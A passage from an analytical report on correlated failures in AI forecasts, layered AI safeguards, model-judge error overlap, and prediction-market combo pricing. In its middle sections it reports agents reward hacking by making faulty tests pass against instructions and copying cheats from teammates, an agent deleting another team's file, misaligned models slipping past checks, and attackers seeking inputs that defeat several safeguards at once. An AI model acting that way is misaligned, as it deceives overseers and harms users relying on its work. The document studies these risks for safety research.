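Comparing models' forecasts directly removes the effect of the shared outcome. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) did this with questions from a Metaculus tournament and found that the strongest standard models made tightly correlated predictions, while Grok 4 and a specially trained model differed more from the rest. Good forecasters should agree to some extent because they are all trying to estimate the same probability. But models can also agree because they copy the same market, in which case they share its errors. Bastani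 and colleagues found that several models copied market forecasts that appeared in their instructions, and that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts.

Spiro also looked for signs that AI forecasts had influenced people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast a few months later. The crowd moved towards the models' later forecasts, but it was also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd had closed an estimated 2.3% of its gap with the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

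This isn't much evidence that people are immune. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users, who were considerably more accurate than the models, are among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people, because the crowd's errors before ChatGPT varied by subject in much the same way as the models' errors. That comparison is only weak evidence because it covers five subjects.

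### When combining forecasts helps

A second forecaster can be worse than the first and still be worth having. Suppose the best available model is unbiased and its errors have a variance of 1. Two weaker unbiased models each have a variance of 1.2, and their errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1.2\,(1+\rho)}{2},$$

which is below 1 whenever ρ is less than two-thirds. At a correlation of 0.5 the weaker pair wins with 0.9, and at 0.9 it loses with 1.14.

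In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of weaker forecasters that could match the strongest one. They used ForecastBench data, including some of its old questions about pairs of events. They arranged 70 AI forecasters into 16 groups and used separate data to learn how much weight to give each forecaster. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest, and in the other five a pair came within 5% of its Brier score. With about 70 candidate pairs per group, a few may have won by luck, although the strongest forecaster was also chosen using the test scores. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

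The same principle applies to combining an AI forecast with an outside forecast, such as a market price. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) distinguishes whether a model would be a good replacement for the outside forecast from whether adjusting the outside forecast towards the model would improve it. A model that would be a bad replacement can still improve the outside forecast in this way, so a leaderboard of individual scores is a poor guide to which models to combine.

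*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same one. Giving each model different evidence also prevented herding. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. The experiment had only 31 questions, too few to reveal anything but a large difference, so it doesn't establish that AI crowds match human ones.

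Even perfectly calibrated experts' forecasts are hard to combine without knowing how their evidence overlaps. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two experts each look at evidence and say 80%. If they saw the same evidence, the right answer is still 80%. If their evidence was independent, each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. A simple average gives 80% in both cases. Peng and colleagues describe earlier research that deals with this by moving averages towards 0 or 1, and moving them further when forecasters have more varied information.

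The two experts' separate track records can't show how far to adjust their combined forecast, because both experts are calibrated whatever the right adjustment is. Finding it would require checking how often events happen when both say 80%.

### Betting a whole benchmark on one scenario

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* argues that forecasting ability is harder to monitor than knowledge about the past or present. One reason is that linked questions reward gambling. If a benchmark has 100 questions that all depend on a single election, with each side equally likely to win, an honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with 0% or 100% accordingly, which gives a perfect score of 0 half the time and the worst possible score of 1 otherwise.

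The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule here. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's 0.25. But people who read leaderboards mostly look at the top, and the gambler has a 50% chance of being there. A company could enter two models that bet on opposite sides, and one would be certain to get a perfect score. With 100 independent questions, the gambler would need to guess more than 75 correctly to beat 0.25, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

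Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Each dataset question in ForecastBench had eight resolution dates, so a surge of protests in one country could change several answers at once. A set of questions about AI progress might be closer to the election example, since unexpectedly fast or slow progress could settle many of them.

Forecasters are still tempted to gamble under the log score if a contest rewards only first place. A gambler who is wrong gets an infinite penalty, but in such a contest that is no worse than any other loss. Scoring the whole joint forecast doesn't remove the temptation either. In the election example, a forecaster who correctly gives each of the two scenarios 50% gets a log score of 0.69 and loses to the gambler whenever the gambler guesses right.

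It helps more to reward forecasters for their scores instead of their rank, and to cover many separate scenarios. If the benchmark covered ten unrelated elections, the gambler would have to predict at least eight correctly to beat the honest forecaster's score of 0.25, which would happen about 5% of the time.

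## Whether AI safeguards fail together, 2025 and 2026

AI developers don't expect any one safeguard to be reliable enough by itself. They train a model to behave well, test it before release, filter what users send and monitor what the model does, hoping that one safeguard will catch what another misses. As in the example of the three safeguards, nobody can work out from the separate failure rates how often all the safeguards fail at once. By late 2026 researchers had measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, and whether bad behaviour spreads from one AI system to another. Both kinds of evidence make it look unwise to assume that safeguards fail independently, although neither directly measures how often safeguards in use fail together.

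### The case for many layers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers of AI systems about as capable as human experts should concentrate on noticing when an attempt to train a well-behaved model has failed, using "many largely-independent lines of defense". The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Its author doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will work. The defences include examining the model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring the model after release. When a check finds something wrong, the developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again.

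Anthropic doesn't consider any of these checks robust enough alone, but expects half a dozen good ones to be enough for systems at this level. A model trying to get past them all would have to hide its intentions in both its internal activity and written reasoning. It would also have to tell real opportunities to do harm from artificial tests, while people regularly spot-checked its work. This is a better argument than multiplying six small probabilities of failure, because it gives a reason to think that fooling one check would not help much with the next.

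The essay also calls for testing the checks together. Researchers who know about every check would build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. The checks would need improving if the model got through, but catching it would be only weak reassurance, since a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind also appeals to defence in depth in its plans for preventing misuse, and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its approach to safety. Dung and Mai accept the general case for layers of safeguards, because catastrophic risks call for an extremely high level of safety and they doubt that any single technique can provide it. But they worry that the layers may all have the same weaknesses.

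### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

To find out, Dung and Mai took seven techniques for making AI systems safe and asked what could defeat each one:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they liked more common.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI system does the rating, guided by written principles.
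- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn the intended behaviour in spite of the supervisor's mistakes.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
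- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai see a non-negligible chance that the technique would fail under that condition.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
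|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | no | no | no | ? | no | yes | yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude with one another | no | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
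| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Lessons from safety training carry over in dangerous ways | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The paper's written discussion is more negative than its table in places. It describes faked good behaviour and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, and extreme capability as a definite problem for Scientist AI.

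RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are easy to adopt, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute both facts to the way all three techniques adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge amount of text. Developers can add the techniques to the way they already build models, but the techniques also inherit whatever the earlier training put into the model. For example, training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, and researchers have linked this to "evil" personas that the model picked up from the original text.

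The three techniques that rely on human raters, AI raters or weak supervisors also need those supervisors to tell good work from bad. If a task is too hard to judge, all three kinds of supervisor may reward the wrong answers. Similarly, the programmers in the Knight and Leveson experiment worked separately but tended to find the same inputs hard.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the weaknesses, but they would cost so much that companies might not use them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, and the only weakness they share in the table is that safety training may carry over in dangerous ways. However, techniques can't always be combined. Representation engineering is easy to add to the three cheap techniques, while debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. The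 techniques that are easiest to combine therefore mostly share the same weaknesses.

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose developers can add one of two safeguards to an existing system. The first fails 30% of the time, whether or not the rest of the system has failed. The second fails only 10% of the time overall, but 50% of the time when the rest of the system has failed. The first is the better addition, despite being less reliable overall, because it stops 70% of the failures that get past the rest of the system, while the second stops 50%.

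Dung and Mai reached the judgments in the table by argument, and they call their analysis exploratory. Nobody has measured the corresponding correlations. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to a condition that never arises, or that arises and defeats only one of them. The table also gives no probabilities for the conditions, so counting a technique's weaknesses doesn't measure its risk.

Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety testing, which make up most of Anthropic's bumpers. They expect such methods to be promising additions because these work so differently from the ones they analyzed. Their analysis is therefore a decent argument against counting RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization as three separate layers, but a much weaker argument against layered safety in general.

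### What ten layers are worth

Dung and Mai compare using one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with using ten that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, which is ten times the risk of using the single technique.

It takes surprisingly little dependence to lose most of the benefit. Suppose that the ten layers follow the beta-factor model for pumps.

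| Share of each layer's failures common to all ten | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

If the ten layers share only 1% of their failures, the risk that all of them fail at once is ten million times higher than if they failed independently. If they share 10%, the ten layers together are no better than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

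Safeguard layers beyond the fourth add little protection if the layers share even 1% of their failures. At that rate, three layers all fail about once in 500 cases, four about once in 900, and ten about once in 1,000.

### When an adversary looks for the gaps

These calculations assume that dangerous situations occur at a fixed rate, like fires at power plants. But people who want to misuse an AI system can choose what they ask it. In the three-safeguard example, an attacker who knew about the disguise would use it every time, and all three safeguards would fail on 51% of requests instead of 2.6%.

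Safeguards can fail together even if they share no component or training method. An attacker who searches long enough may find requests that defeat otherwise unrelated safeguards at the same time. The search is then the common cause of the failures, and a test on ordinary harmful requests may not reveal this risk.

Average success rates can be a poor guide to what a determined person can do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests on AI models, includes results from contests in which people try to make models misbehave. Across 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that same chance, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 26% of them ever succeeded, and those who did averaged 133 successes.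 Many of the others may have given up early, but skill probably matters too.

The model itself could also be the adversary. Anthropic concedes that some misaligned models would try to subvert the checks. It also says that a model could evade them without intending to. If developers repeatedly catch a misaligned model, change the training and try again, the model that finally passes may be a misaligned one that the checks happen to miss.

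Bayes' theorem shows how much this depends on shared blind spots. Suppose that each attempt at training produces a misaligned model with probability *p*, that such a model gets past every check with probability *m*, and that a well-aligned model always passes. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}.$$

If six checks each miss 20% of misaligned models, and they miss independently, the share that gets past all six, *m*, is 0.0064%. If 1% of misaligned models have a feature that defeats all six, *m* is about 1%.

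| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Risk after passing, if checks miss independently | Risk after passing, with a 1% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 50% |

Anthropic thinks developers with excellent versions of all the proposed checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much. It warns that with only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions might be too many. The table suggests that if alignment often fails, even good checks must overlap very little. However, the table treats each attempt as a fresh start. Real developers would learn from the models they caught, which should make later attempts safer, but they might also train models to be harder to catch.

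Defenders of layered safeguards reply that several safeguards are still harder to get past than one, particularly if they are diverse, because a request or a model then has to satisfy several unrelated conditions at the same time. Secrecy about the safeguards can also help. If an adversary cannot tell which safeguard blocked a request, it is harder to defeat them one at a time. Similarly, a lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but a thief needs at most 30 tries if the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit.

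Making attacks harder can stop many attackers without stopping the best ones. Secrets also get out as people talk and experiment, and secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to check whether the safeguards share a weakness. Anthropic's proposed test avoids relying on secrecy, because the researchers trying to defeat the checks would know about all of them. Anthropic limits its claim to systems not much more capable than people. It thinks models beyond that level might find ways around the checks that no human tester would have thought of.

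### How often models make the same mistakes

Many safeguards on AI systems are themselves AI models. If a developer uses one model to check another, the check is useful only when the two fail on different things.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

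| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement occurs simply because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters more for a monitor that only has to answer yes or no.

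A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring joint failure. Twenty firms each chose a model at random to rank applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the difference is not all due to shared error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. This matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by luck alone. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they were independent, the similarity is

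$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Goel and colleagues used nine models to judge the written answers of 39 others and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable.

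Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when one model's answers served as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions it couldn't answer. Both problems are likely when a model is used to check a more capable one.

### Panels of models

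Both of those studies tested models that have since been surpassed, and both looked at models mainly in pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger group. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes by the formula for the effective number of forecasters.

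All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The task slightly exaggerates the problem, because people often disagree about such sentences and an answer marked wrong may be defensible.

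Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on the same 5.2% of the problems. A system that picks one model's answer, by voting or otherwise, can't be right on those problems, so its accuracy can't exceed 94.8%. Chen then compared the observed rate of shared failure with the predictions of several statistical models of dependence.

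| Method | Predicted rate at which all 67 are wrong |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, using the correlation between right-or-wrong results by mistake | 0.16% |
| Gaussian copula with one common factor, using the correlation between hidden scores | 2.1% |
| Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for every pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, which allows for tail dependence | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

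The top row mistakenly uses one correlation in place of another, and the two differ widely in Vasicek's model of loans. Even without that error, the predictions are only about half the observed rate. Chen compares this shortfall to the correlation skew in CDO pricing. The likely explanation is that every model fails on some problems for a shared reason.

The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also make all 67 models look wrong at once. But Chen proves, without relying on these problems, that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail.

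Multiple-choice tests may hide joint failures, because with enough models, one will usually guess right. When Chen turned a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science into one with written answers, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of the questions.

### Does it help to use a different company's model?

A common precaution is to check one company's model with another company's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps, using 15 freely available models. They measured false agreement, which is how often two models accept the same false claim. As with any two yes-or-no events, the models' separate error rates and the correlation between their errors determine this rate.

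In one comparison, choosing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit is so small because false agreement also depends on each model's error rate. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from a different family, at least at these error rates.

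Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. Two models that accept both claims must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. But like the coherence checks for forecasts, this check misses consistent mistakes, such as when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset.

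All these experiments use questions with known answers, so the results may not carry over to safeguards, which do a different job. A monitor may recognize a dangerous request that it couldn't carry out itself, so its blind spots might overlap less with those of the model it watches. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the overlap could also be greater when one model judges another's writing instead of a fixed list of claims. The experiments are a reason to count a check by a second model as less than a second independent test, but they don't show how correlated the failures of real safeguards are.

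### When one failure causes another

Systems can fail together through a common cause, which affects each one separately, or through contagion, in which one system's failure makes another's more likely. A record of which systems failed together may not show which process was at work. Using different models helps most against a common cause, while keeping systems from seeing one another's failures helps against contagion. An experimenter can tell the two apart by causing one failure on purpose and checking whether others follow.

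In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around the tests and to report the problem if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

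Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In other experiments, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Vaid planted cheating submissions in the record and varied their number.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
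| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Because only the record changed, this is good evidence of contagion. But Vaid also found a common cause, a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty team record and no such sentence. One sentence in shared instructions could therefore lead several agents to cheat without any of them seeing another do it.

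Tests on single agents would badly underestimate the risk that a whole team cheats. If each of four agents cheats 7% of the time, independently of the others, all four cheat about once in 42,000 tasks. But Vaid found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. If any one of the four starts and the others each copy it at that rate, all four cheat about one time in five. This calculation is rough because it combines rates from different experiments and assumes that the system accepts the first cheat, but no plausible adjustment would eliminate the difference.

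In one experiment, cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record cheated. Testing the reviewer alone would have revealed no problem. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted.

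Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That last comparison isolates contagion less well than the one in the table. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make neighbours cheat together even without copying. Agents were also more likely to cheat after seeing honest teammates fail (14%) than when the record was empty (0%). But contagion surely accounts for much of the difference, because only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 whose record was empty.

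The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. All the networks used GPT-5.6 Luna, so every agent had the same susceptibility, which is itself a common cause of failure. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A network that mixed the two models might limit the spread of cheating, but Vaid didn't test one.

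The spread of cheating also had limits. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the second problem.

Outside the laboratory it is harder to tell contagion from a common cause. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that used a message board to share ways of cheating. The bad behaviour seemed to spread from agent to agent, but an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that read it may have been those most inclined to cheat anyway. Nobody planted the first message at random, and the foundation considers it unclear how strongly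 the behaviour spread.

### What a cheating rate leaves out

Gray Swan began publishing its tracker in December 2026, with 17 benchmarks covering hazards such as help with chemical weapons. For reward hacking, it gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

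These figures are useful for choosing a single model, but much less so for choosing two models to work together, or one to check the other, because they don't show whether the models cheat in the same scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Neon might cheat every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or it might cheat 8% of the time in all of them.

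| How the cheating might be distributed | Chance that both cheat in a random scenario |
|---|---|
| Neon cheats in two scenarios, and Hydrogen only in others | 0% |
| Each cheats equally often in every scenario | 1.5% |
| Neon cheats in two scenarios, and Hydrogen always cheats in both | 8.0% |

All three rows fit the published averages. Cheating rates for each scenario would narrow the possibilities. We could then apply Littlewood and Miller's formula for pairs of programs, replacing inputs with scenarios, to calculate the chance that two models working separately both cheat. Even then, 25 scenarios from 11 environments would give a rough estimate, since scenarios that share an environment may have the same flaw.

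The formula assumes that neither agent influences the other, so agents that can see each other's work need a further test. Vaid recommends that evaluations of leading models let agents see the graded work of others. Testers could run each pair in the same scenarios both apart and together. Any rise in joint cheating when the agents work together would measure contagion. If joint cheating exceeds the product of their separate cheating rates even when they work apart, that would point to a common cause. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but publishing results by scenario number, from 1 to 25, would allow these comparisons without revealing the scenarios' contents.

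## Combination bets on commercial exchanges, 2025 and 2026

Testers can run two AI models through the same scenarios many times to measure how often both misbehave. Forecasts of which AI risks will occur together over the next ten years have to rely on judgment, because nobody can rerun the decade. Hanson's early trials tried to gather such judgments through markets in which people mostly bet points. In 2025 and 2026, commercial exchanges began to take real money on combinations of events, and people bet billions of dollars, nearly all of it on sport. The prices are a poorer guide to how events depend on each other than the sums might suggest.

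### From one football game to millions of combinations

On 2 September 2025 the American exchange Kalshi notified its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), of a contract that seemed designed to cover several outcomes at once (O'Boyle, 2025). The CFTC did not object, and Kalshi posted a ready-made bet on the opening game of the American football season. Few people traded it (James, 2025, *Prediction Market Parlays Are Here*). Later that month Kalshi let customers build their own combinations, which it calls combos and bettors call parlays. Each event in a combination is called a leg.

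In the first 11 weeks, combos made up less than 5% of Kalshi's sports trading, but they passed 20% in the opening week of the college basketball tournament in March 2026, according to Legal Sports Report. Kalshi's rival Polymarket launched combos on its offshore site on 10 June, for the football World Cup, and processed the first one on its US exchange on 5 August (O'Boyle, 2026, *Polymarket Test-Launches Parlays On US Exchange, Months After Self-Certifying Them*). Within days of the full US release, combos made up more than a fifth of trading on that exchange.

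On one weekend in September 2026, Kalshi's customers traded 2.16 million different combinations ("combos") with a total of 19.5 million legs. Combos made up 61% of the weekend's $4.89 billion volume, and nearly half of that combo volume came from bets with at least 11 legs (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*). *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that combos and ordinary sports contracts together made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November, while finance and economics made up less than 1%.

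These volumes count each contract as a full dollar even if it cost a fraction of a cent. Breen's *Polymarket US Combos Surge to More Than 20% of Trading Volume* cites an analysis by the researcher Omar El Safy in which $1 of cash produced about $11.70 of combo volume, compared with $2.30 on the rest of Kalshi. In an extreme case, on a record Saturday in September, long-shot parlays provided 38% of $3.01 billion in volume on $4.1 million of stakes, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*. Those stakes were about a third of a cent for each dollar of possible winnings.

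### How a customer gets a price

In Hanson's design a program quotes a price on every combination, but the commercial exchanges ask dealers instead.

A customer on Kalshi chooses the legs and an amount, and the exchange sends the request to all its dealers. Interested dealers reply with prices, which Kalshi hides from the other dealers. If the customer accepts a quote, the dealer has a short time to confirm it. Polymarket gives dealers 400 milliseconds to reply, then shows the customer the best price and allows ten seconds to accept it, according to Polymarket's *Combos*. In some cases the dealer gets one more second to back out.

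Oddpool, a data company, counted 12,178 requests on Kalshi in 90 seconds. People can't price bets that fast, so dealers use programs. InGame points out that few firms can compete on price at this speed. Ordinary customers can usually take only the "yes" side of a combo, so they have no easy way to bet against one they think is overpriced.

The prices therefore include a large margin. Customers lost about 15 cents of every dollar they bet on Kalshi parlays in the first four months of 2026, according to Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data*. Estimates in EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) imply a similar loss of about 14 cents per dollar on $7.1 billion of bets since September 2025. These losses are lower than is typical for sportsbook parlays, but the margin still means that a combo's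 price is not a direct measure of the joint probability.

### Prices that no probabilities could justify

*ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) has the best public data on the quality of these prices. The spread, which is the gap between the price to buy a contract and the price to sell it, averaged 11.89 cents on 549 Kalshi combos and 5.12 cents on 999 single events with similar amounts outstanding.

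Combining the best buying and selling quotes from different dealers barely narrowed the spread, which already averaged 12.08 cents for the best single dealer. Spreads averaged 24.30 cents on combos with two legs and 8.60 cents on those with five or more, but long combos are also cheap. El Safy put the price of a typical Kalshi combo at 8.6 cents, so the spread on a long combo could be as large as its price.

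Rana and colleagues also requested prices for 33 pairs, each made of a basketball game and a tennis match. The two results should be almost independent, so the fair price is roughly the product of the single prices. All 33 quotes were higher than this product, and 13 of them (39%) were higher than the price of one of the legs, which breaks the Fréchet upper bound. In the most extreme case, the basketball leg cost 82 cents, the tennis leg cost 14 cents, and the pair cost 80 cents. Buying the tennis leg alone would have been better, since it pays whenever the pair does and cost less than a fifth as much.

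The 39% is a weak estimate of how often this happens. The pairs came from only three basketball prices and eleven tennis prices, and all 13 violations involved six of the tennis matches. For four other matches, every quote was within about 5 cents of the product. The dealers seem more likely to have quoted absurd prices on bets they didn't want than to have misjudged dependence. Either way, a reader who used the quotes as joint forecasts would have been badly wrong.

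The prices of ordinary contracts can also contradict each other. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues studied Polymarket contracts that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. Some contradictions were within one market, where the prices of all possible outcomes didn't add up to $1 as they should. Others were between markets, such as one on which team would win and another on whether it would win by at least two goals. To find linked markets without checking every possible combination, they grouped markets by date and topic, then used a language model to look for logical connections.

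Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made $40 million from the two kinds of contradiction together. Such profits give traders a reason to correct inconsistent prices, although they risk completing only one half of the trade. But like the coherence checks for language models, the method detects only logical links. Saguillo and colleagues call two markets independent if every combination of their results is possible, so markets on two safeguards that nearly always fail together would count as independent.

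### A market maker that learns from combinations

ParlayMarket is also the name of the system that Rana and colleagues propose to replace the dealers. It gives every pattern of outcomes a probability from one formula:

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \theta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if event *i* happens and 0 otherwise. Each $\theta_i$ makes one event more or less likely, and each $W_{ij}$ makes two events more or less likely to happen together. Ten events need 10 of the first kind of number and 45 of the second, instead of the full 1,023. To price a combination, the program adds up the probabilities of all the patterns in which every leg happens.

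The program learns these numbers from trades. Consider again the bets on rain on Monday and Tuesday. All the numbers start at zero, so each day has a 50% chance of rain and the chance of rain on both is 25%. A trader who thinks it should be 40% buys the combination until its price reaches that level. The program treats the trader's price $p^*$ as evidence, compares it with its own price *p*, and takes a small step in the direction that reduces the expected log score:

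$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \eta\,\nabla_\varphi\big[-p^*\ln p - (1-p^*)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

Here $\varphi$ stands for all the θs and *W*s, and η is the step size. With η at 0.2, the value in the main simulations, both θs rise to 0.02 and *W* rises to 0.03. The model's chance of rain rises only to 26.1% for both days together and to 50.9% for each day. If later traders keep pricing the pair at 40% and each day at 50%, each θ settles near −1.39 and *W* near 2.77, which reproduce all three prices.

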